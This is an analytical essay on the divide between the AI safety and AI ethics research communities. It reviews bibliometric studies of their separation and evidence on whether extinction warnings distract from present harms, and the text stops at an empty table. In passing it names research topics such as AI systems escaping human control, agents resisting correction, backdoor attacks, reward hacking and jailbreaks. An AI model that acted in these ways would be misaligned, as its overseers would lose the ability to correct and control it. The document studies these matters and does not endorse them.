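# How framing a risk as catastrophe or as near-term harm affects safety research coalitions

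## The near-term and long-term AI risk communities

People who study a dangerous technology or a natural hazard have to choose how to frame it. They can speak of catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, of damage that is happening now or expected soon, or of both. A frame is an account of what is wrong, who gets hurt, how soon, and what people should do about it. It influences which work governments and donors fund and whether neighbouring groups join in.

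The choice between these framings divides two AI research communities. The AI safety community mainly studies severe risks from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control and people who misuse powerful systems. It worries most about catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The AI ethics community mainly studies near-term harm from systems that exist now or will soon, including biased decisions, lost privacy, poor working conditions, and organisations that are not held accountable for what their software does. Outsiders easily miss the difference. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were near-synonyms until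 2022, when he began working on safety at OpenAI and learned that the communities "despise each other".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety publications and laboratories. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to contest an automated decision come up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risks, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) and errors on inputs unlike the training data come up almost only in the safety papers. Both groups study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but they ask different questions. On models that anyone can download, for instance, ethics researchers ask who is liable and safety researchers ask how people might misuse them. *Mind the Gap!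 Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as treating AI alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers as treating it as one of justice.

### How the split took shape

Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described AI experts as already divided over whether superintelligent computers deserved attention. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the factions "futurists," who want attention on the potential for radically transformative AI, and "presentists," who want it on AI that exists or soon will.

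Baum traces the futurists to the early days of the field, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would far surpass human intelligence. After early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to see more ambitious claims as a risk to their respectability. The dispute intensified after 2014, when deep learning began to produce striking results and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* attracted celebrity readers. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, likened worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This is the distraction argument, the claim that concern about catastrophic risk takes attention or money away from present harms. The Wharton professor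 Ethan Mollick was still making it in November 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

Baum attributes the dispute to the two sides' different starting points. Some futurists simply want to build a general intelligence. Others start from the ethical premise that future lives count as much as present ones, and are interested in AI only because it might change the course of civilisation. They weigh AI against nuclear war and climate change, and hardly at all against biased sentencing software. Presentists start with existing systems and ask what they do. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong also leads some futurists to pass over it, because they count so many future people equally.

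Baum proposed dividing the field instead between people who want AI to benefit society and people who build it for its intellectual interest. The first group could change the profession's norms, press for policy, and do technical research useful for both near-term and long-term AI. For example, an armed drone that must spare civilians and a superintelligent stock trader that must not attack people both raise the problem of a machine that does harm while pursuing another goal. This division fitted 2018 better than it fits the present. Baum's presentists were mostly ordinary AI engineers, many of them uninterested in social effects. Today's AI ethics community already cares about society, and disagrees with the AI safety community about which harms to prioritize.

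In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that near-term and long-term issues are connected in both directions, a case that does not depend on anyone changing sides. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations set up now could shape how advanced AI turns out, so people who worry about the distant future should care about the present. People who work on present problems could also use the long-term community's forecasting and contingency planning. By 2021, Stix and Maas were calling the gulf between the communities "alleged" in *Bridging the gap*.

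Agreeing that near-term and long-term work are connected does not settle which should take priority. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that works on present harms. They accept that long-term risks are serious and that the two kinds of work could inform each other. But they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually endless line of future generations, because no present injustice could ever outweigh the result. They argue that cooperation on those terms always puts one side's concerns second.

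### The extinction statement and the politics of risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May. Its single sentence declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show people who took them seriously how many others did too.

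The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signers a "historic coalition" and described work on existing harms as crucial too. A coalition here means groups that act together on a shared demand or programme while keeping their own reasons and aims. The signers, who included climate scientists, nuclear experts and a congressman, shared a priority, but the one-sentence statement they signed proposed no law, limit or budget that they could work for together.

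Critics objected at once, and Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected their objections in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Some called the risk speculative or feared that attention to it would distract from real harms. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson saw an attempt to interfere with regulation, particularly the European Union's coming AI Act.

Sætra and Danaher's main contribution was to separate two arguments that the critics and the signers were having at once. One is about the risk itself, meaning how likely the event is and how bad it would be. For this argument, they recommend ordinary risk management, in which an analyst places each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. In their hypothetical illustration, extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while discrimination by AI systems is almost certain and has a lower overall impact. A company may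 then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it, and no step in this process requires it to ignore one risk because another exists.

The other argument is about the politics of risk: who raises a danger, whose interests the talk serves, and which futures it makes seem normal. Bryson's charge is part of this argument. Companies can benefit from discussing a real danger, so no estimate of the probability of extinction could answer the charge, and proof that a company benefits would not change the estimate.

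The distinction is useful, but Sætra and Danaher admit that it won't get everyone to cooperate. Some critics hold that choosing which risks to put on a grid is already political. Others tie concern with extinction to an ideology that they trace to eugenics, and are unlikely to collaborate on filling in the grid.

The two communities also do not account for everyone. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes many more than two positions and finds fault with every available label. It finds it odd to call one side "ethics" when prominent moral philosophers work with the other, or to use "safety" for work that leaves out people injured by biased systems. It suggests that the main real disagreement may be a narrow one about how likely people are to build autonomous systems that nobody can control.

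### Four questions under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made the most careful attack on the labels. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four separate matters:

- capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- impacts: do the effects on society come at once or far in the future?
- certainty: do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
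- extremity: does the work cover effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each distinction is a matter of degree. One author defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is, so the two terms were not opposites.

The confusion has produced arguments that don't address the opposing view. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case had never depended on its coming soon. The dispute over dates hid their disagreement about whether work on the problem today was important and feasible. The labels also fail to cover some research, because present systems can have very long-lasting effects. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives the example of algorithmic bias, unemployment and concentrated corporate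 power combining to lock in extreme inequality. A researcher who studies that is working on both current capabilities and distant impacts, and doesn't clearly belong to either camp.

The four answers can differ widely for AI-aided cyberattacks. An attacker may need only a current model that makes malware easier to write, or a far more capable one that can plan a campaign and copy itself to new machines unaided. The impacts may come within hours if the attack locks a hospital's records, or take years if the target is a water or power network that slowly comes to depend on AI until its operators cannot run it without AI.

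Criminals will almost certainly keep using AI, but the likelihood of a catastrophic attack is a matter of judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Each rated those of 24 risks that fell within their expertise. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks, which formed a single category, gave on average a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and 12% if they added pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These figures are averages of opinion, and the category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so the figure for cyberattacks alone could be quite different.

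On the study's scale of extremity, "substantial" harm begins at a single casualty or $1 million of damage, and "catastrophic" harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion lost. One model could help with attacks at both ends of the scale. An attack on a national payments system might therefore be near-term on two of the questions, because it uses today's technology and does its damage in a day, and long-term on the other two, because it is speculative and extreme.

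### Why the time labels fit badly in late 2026

When the labels came into use, most people who feared advanced AI thought it was decades away. Häggström notes that a respected 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years ahead, and that by 2024 estimates were often under ten years. He proposed dropping the term "long-term".

Events since then have strengthened his case. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of that risk over the next ten years. Many of the people who would die in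 such an event are alive now. This weakens the AlgorithmWatch objection, at least against people who hold this view, because their concern doesn't depend on counting future generations.

The label "near-term" has become just as outdated, because people who study present problems no longer think of them as small. In the Delphi study, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic safeguards in place, at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for both environmental harm and dangerous AI capabilities. The threshold for catastrophe partly explains these figures, since a loss of $100 billion is far short of extinction. Even so, experts rated topics once classed as "ethics" and topics once classed as "safety" about equally likely to cause catastrophe over the same five years.

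*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes replacing the time labels with urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how long anyone has to intervene, so a catastrophe can be urgent before it happens if the time to prevent it is short. Much of the dispute would remain under better labels, because people would still disagree about whether uncontrollable AI is likely and how much weight to give an extreme possibility compared with a harm that can already be documented. In the month Coxon resigned, security experts responded to talk of extinction by pointing to recorded incidents, which they thought called for tighter oversight rather than panic, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

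### What a change of frame can alter

A frame affects a field partly through the field's mandate, the problems that funders and the public expect and pay it to work on. Widening adds near-term harms, smaller events or benefits to a mandate that began with a catastrophe. Replacement happens when the new problems push out the original one.

The meaning of "AI safety" has broadened. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an insider's recollection by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, dates the term to about 2015. In the author's view, people worried about extinction adopted it to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but it also meant that someone could be an AI safety researcher with no interest in extinction, and some of the original group began to say "AI existential safety"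 to distinguish their original concern.

That story involves two of the outcomes that a choice of frame can change, credibility and research focus. Funding is the third.

Credibility is the degree to which people outside a field treat its claims as grounds for action. Press coverage is poor evidence of it, because reporters also cover ideas they find ridiculous. Better evidence comes from experiments that show different people different frames and then measure trust or support, and from official assessments that include the risk. For example, Sætra and Danaher point out that the US National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" among existential risks in 2021.

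The evidence on funding is budgets and grants before and after the change in framing, compared with the money going to neighbouring fields. Displacement, a loss in one line of work caused by growth in another, is hard to establish because two budgets can rise together while one rises less than it otherwise would have, and one can fall for reasons unconnected with the other. Timing can also be misleading, since the extinction statement came six months after the release of ChatGPT, which would have brought money into the field however people framed the risk.

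Research focus is what people in the field spend their time on. Papers, projects and staff are better evidence of it than a new name or mission statement, which is weak evidence. Both the amount of work on the original problem and its share of the field need to be measured, because the share falls when a field adds other work. A fall in the amount, as people and money move to the new problems, is evidence that they are replacing the original one.

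## How far apart the two research communities are

Two recent studies used thousands of papers to measure the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. One mapped co-authorship, and the other measured how often papers in each field discuss the other field. Both found a wide separation, but the most quoted number from each oversimplifies the gap.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues: four large machine learning conferences, five venues that cover language processing, and three that specialise in ethics, fairness or security. Most of these papers concern neither AI safety nor AI ethics, so the two filtered them in stages. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and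 "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance", and kept any paper that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also about half of the papers that should have been excluded.

Roytburg and Miller therefore passed the 11,831 surviving papers to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told it to keep only those mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

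Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 3/4. A paper that scored 1 was labeled "pure" safety, one that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Authors were scored the same way, using all their papers. The labels depend on wording, and some of the keywords are broad. "Validation" counts as a safety term, for example, so a fairness paper that mentions validating a model could be labeled mixed.

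Roytburg and Miller built the network by linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper in the collection, which cut the number from 20,690 to 4,564. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group.

In an example network of six people, Ana, Ben and Cal work on safety, and Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Each safety researcher has written with the other two, for three links. Dee has written with Eli, and Eli with Fay, for two more. Cal and Dee have also written together. Five of the six links stay inside a group, so overall homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Four links involve a safety researcher and three of them stay inside the safety group, so homophily for safety is 75%. For ethics it is two out of three, or 67%. The overall figure is higher than both because the link between Cal and Dee counts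 only once in the overall total, but is also included in each group's smaller total.

Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They say this means more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field or the other.

That description can't be right, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller give no rule for counting links to mixed authors, but it is possible to work out roughly what they did. Let S be the number of links between two safety authors, E the number between two ethics authors, and X the number that cross between the groups. If every link is one of these three kinds, then:

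- S/(S + X) = 0.735, so S is about 2.77X
- E/(E + X) = 0.682, so E is about 2.14X
- (S + E)/(S + E + X) = 4.91/5.91, or 83.1%

This matches the published overall figure. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, every other overall figure they report, including those for smaller versions of the network, so they must have counted two groups rather than three.

Dropping the mixed authors can't have produced the two groups. Authors who wrote only pure safety papers can't have shared a paper with authors who wrote only pure ethics papers, so without mixed authors there would be no links between the groups and homophily would be 100%. Most likely, each mixed author went to whichever side their score was nearer.

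How mixed authors are counted makes a large difference. Suppose Cal and Dee are both mixed. Assigning them to sides gives 83%, as before. Treating mixed authors as a third group gives 50%, because only three of the six links (Ana with Ben, Eli with Fay, Cal with Dee) would join people of the same kind. Leaving them out gives 100%. The 83.1% figure means that about four in five links join people who lean the same way, many of whom have used the vocabulary of both fields.

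Even so, the figure is far above chance. If authors kept the same number of links but chose their partners at random, about 51% of links would stay inside a group. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of null model, or randomized versions of the network. One shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, and the other rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was well above both in the real network.

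Neither test corrects for a circularity in the method. When two people write a paper together, its keywords go into both of their scores and push them towards the same label. For someone with only two papers, one shared paper can determine about half of the score. Some homophily would appear even if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the artificial networks but leaves it in the real one, so the measured divide includes it. Scoring each pair of authors only on papers they did not write together would avoid the problem, and would probably give a figure below 83.1%.

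A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. Homophily is 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of people who publish in both fields. When they removed the 400 most connected nodes, homophily for safety papers rose to 62.0%.

### How many steps apart they are

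Roytburg and Miller calculated what share of all pairs of authors were connected within a given number of co-authorship steps. If Ana and Dee have never written together but have both written with Cal, they are two steps apart.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

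About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the gap is modest. Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a random safety researcher than a random ethics researcher, because the ethics network is scattered. The share of safety–ethics pairs within seven steps of each other is only one percentage point below the average for pairs within a field, a difference that could easily be chance.

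Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the top 1% lie on 58.0%. They conclude that the exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few central people.

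The null models weaken this conclusion considerably. The top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the paths with shuffled labels and 77.0% with rewired links, so prolific authors would be nearly as important if the labels meant nothing. Removing authors doesn't show that the network is unusually fragile either. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 5% fell to 50.8%, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with rewired links.

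A small share of researchers also connects many of the others within AI safety. For *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers. More than 95% of them belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter when everyone was ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Readers objected that the students had chosen papers considered canonical on a few online forums and reading lists, and that a wider selection might look different. Roytburg and Miller's results call for the same caution because they left out preprints and company reports, where much safety research first appears.

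Co-authorship shows who works together but is poor evidence of why. A lawyer who studies hiring software and an engineer who studies backdoor attacks may never write a paper together simply because they have different skills and work in different departments. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the separation stems from the distraction argument and what they call the scoping argument, the complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Both complaints are real, but the co-authorship network doesn't record what researchers think of each other, and people can read and cite work by researchers they never write with. A useful comparison would be the same measurement for two neighbouring specialities with no history of quarrelling, such as computer vision and robotics. If their homophily were also around 80%, a feud would explain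 little of the separation between the two communities.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

In the revised version of their comparison of 3,555 ethics and safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the content of each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. A score of 1 or 2 counts as low, and combining the two scales gives four modes. The table covers the 3,536 papers with full text, and the counts by field for the disengaged papers are approximate.

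| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 1,690 | 1,680 | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

A coexisting paper addresses the concerns of both fields but not their disagreements. A bridging paper discusses the disagreements but still tries to build something that serves both fields. A confronting paper discusses the other field mainly to reject its view of the problem.

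The disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, even if it borrows that field's methods. Someone who writes about bias in loan decisions has little reason to discuss loss of control, and most papers in any specialised field would probably score the same way. A more telling result is that 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field or its literature, but the great majority of those do so only in passing.

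The scores are not very certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by hand all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, plus 100 drawn at random from the disengaged ones. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed, they then read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62 and left 163 papers in the rare modes.

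The higher figures are not independent confirmation, because the human judges had read the model's reasons before settling on their final scores. The check also covered only 100 of the disengaged papers. Even if all 100 were correctly classified, the error rate among the rest could still be as high as about 3%, and 3% of 3,373 is about 100 papers. Moving those papers to the rare modes could raise the total there by more than half. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode, but comparisons between the rare modes, which have 32, 59 and 72 papers, need some care.

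The gap in how often the two fields confront each other is too large for most of these doubts to explain. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers confront it. Some of these ethics papers argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others argue that such worries distract from near-term harms. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing what ethics researchers think. Bridging is about equally common among papers that mention the other field, at 4.8% for ethics and 5.4% for safety.

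This pattern has more than one possible explanation, and text alone doesn't show which is right. Ethics researchers may feel that safety researchers are crowding them out, and so have more reason to object. Safety researchers may be more open to the other field, or may see no need to answer its criticisms.

Fewer than 1% of these papers are confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the position that each of the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions, and about 17 (1.4%) rejected it. If these labels are correct, even papers that attack the other field's outlook mostly accept that the specific dangers are real, but nobody checked the labels against independent human judgements.

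Published papers are also poor evidence of contempt between the communities, because reviewers and editors tend to remove it. The study left out blogs and social media, where people argue more freely. Scott Aaronson's remark about the communities' mutual contempt could be accurate about the researchers even if little of that contempt appears in conference proceedings.

Neither study recorded who paid for the research, so neither can show that one field grew by drawing funding away from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation, but that their method doesn't cover these factors. Papers also reveal little about political alliances, because two groups can support the same law without writing papers together.

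### Research problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the most practical way to bring the fields closer is to find research problems that both care about. They set aside the harder tasks of merging the communities or reconciling their moral outlooks.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, objected to equating AI safety with preventing existential risk. They argued that doing so may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the existential risk to oppose safety measures in general. They wanted to place AI safety in the tradition of aviation safety and other engineering fields that make technology reliable.

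They based this on a review of 383 papers, chosen from 2,783 that they found through two academic databases and the references of well-known work. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers systems that make mistakes on messy or unusual data. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes the papers on existential risk along with mathematical work on agents that alter their own code or resist correction.

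The review shows that much research on making AI safe has nothing to do with extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the AI safety community. Its database search looked for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to collect many engineering studies of robustness, whether or not their authors considered themselves AI safety researchers. The search left out the online forums and most of the preprints where people worried about existential risk publish. The review also didn't test whether the existential framing drives anyone away.

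Those 383 papers later became part of the safety collection in the study of the four modes, and the two fields overlap least on the papers' subject. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confronting papers dealt with the safety field's methods for making systems robust to attacks and unfamiliar inputs, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Presenting safety as ordinary engineering may make it more respectable, but on this evidence it hasn't yet given the two communities much to discuss with each other.

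The two communities engage with each other most over value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on human values. About three in ten of the bridging and confronting papers covered methods of moral reasoning, such as finding out what people value and where their values conflict. A similar share covered reward modelling, in which developers train a system on a learned estimate of what people want. About one in ten disengaged papers covered either. Bridging papers typically apply a technique from safety research to a question from ethics, such as whose values a model should follow. Confronting papers criticize this step and express doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

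The two communities also engage with each other on how to frame catastrophe. About 44% of bridging papers, and the same share of confronting papers, dealt with how to anticipate catastrophic risk or whether people describe it properly, compared with 21% of coexisting papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see more promise in some less contested topics. The largest is what a test of an AI system can prove. About three quarters of the papers in the rare modes, from both fields, address it, and they make much the same complaint. Ethics researchers point out that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model's statements are true may instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains "not". The two groups could write a common standard for such tests without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

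A second topic is safeguards that interfere with one another. Filters that reduce toxic language can make a model worse at handling text by or about marginalised groups, so a measure that looks like progress to one field may cause the harm that the other studies. Mathematical results also show that making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. A systematic study of such conflicts would need people who understand both aims.

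Other openings have had little attention. Only six papers in the rare modes discussed whether many AI systems could be dangerous together even if each is safe alone, for example because they share a flawed component. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discussed public oversight, such as independent audits and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from ethics did, which is surprising because accountability is a traditional concern of ethics research.

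Roytburg and Miller make similar proposals. They want conferences with joint tracks and mixed review panels, and they suggest that ethics researchers audit models for bias using safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model. They also propose a benchmark that a model could pass only by both treating different groups of people fairly and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The benchmark would combine fairness with robustness, the area where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no contact between the fields.

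## What talk of catastrophe does to public concern and support

The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms is about the public and the governments that answer to it, while research papers show what the two communities study. The evidence on the public comes from surveys, experiments and records of what people search for and share, which measure different things. Concern is how likely or serious people think a danger is. Willingness to act is what they would do about it, such as signing a petition or changing their vote. Trust is whether they believe the person giving the warning. Attention is the time and space that people, newspapers and lawmakers give a subject. A message can raise concern without making anyone act, and people can believe a danger is real while distrusting whoever warned them.

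### The distraction argument

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The question had recently reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, points out. The editors' complaint depends on four claims:

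1. People and institutions can attend to only a few dangers at a time.
2. Talk of catastrophe draws their attention to catastrophe.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention.
4. Governments act on the dangers that get attention, so present harms also get weaker laws.

Attention is limited, and Blake Richards and three co-authors added in *Noema* magazine in July 2023 that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society can fix on one subject. But talk of extinction won't necessarily take attention from AI's present harms. It might instead take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or get people reading about AI in general.

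Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI in a month, 50 of them on present harms. A warning about extinction then raises the monthly total to 300, with 90 on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number has nearly doubled. Whether the warning has distracted from present harms depends on whether lawmakers respond to the share or the number.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a less direct version of the distraction argument, in which extinction talk feeds hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent and helps companies avoid discussing current harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it also gave people more reason to worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while calling for self-regulation could draw attention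 away from present harms, as could warnings that cover only future systems and openly play down current problems. If that is right, the risk of distraction comes more from how people talk about extinction than from the subject itself.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was an early test of the claim that laws follow attention. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He sees the order as one of many cases in which the safety and ethics camps benefited from each other despite being generally unwilling to work together. Still, nobody knows what the order would have contained without the news coverage of extinction risk.

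### Does one worry push out another?

The argument is based on a psychological hypothesis called the "finite pool of worry", which is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when a new threat alarms them they worry less about old ones. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Researchers later used it to explain why more people doubted climate change after the 2008 recession.

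COVID-19 provided a better test of whether a new threat reduces concern about climate change, because it arrived suddenly. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of four ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

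Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell sharply during the pandemic. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that the share of Facebook links mentioning climate change fell by 80% in the United States. The number of those links fell too, so an increase in pandemic stories doesn't explain the drop. Sharing recovered briefly during the record wildfires that autumn, especially in the western states.

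Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence of a finite pool of worry. An early version of the study, presented in 2020, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. As attention to the pandemic grew, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic directly affected, increased.

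A third of the people in Evensen and colleagues' first survey didn't answer the second, and school strikes and other climate news between the two may have offset some of the pandemic's effect. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, says research on whether worry is finite has had mixed results and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

On balance, these results support the part of the distraction argument that concerns attention. A dramatic new danger can displace an older one from public discussion even when people still consider the older one just as serious. The comparison with AI is imperfect because COVID-19 was the immediate threat and climate change the slower one, whereas critics of extinction talk fear that a distant danger will crowd out an immediate one. Extinction and biased software are also both concerns about AI, so interest in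 one could spread to the other, as interest in the pandemic spread to unemployment.

### What people think after reading about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on AI itself in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. One group read five items about existential threats, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

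Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated only capability. In the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated likelihood and impact. In the third, in June, 4,800 Americans rated all three.

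The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table compares ratings of immediate harms among people who saw the same headlines with ratings in the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses in the study.

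| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
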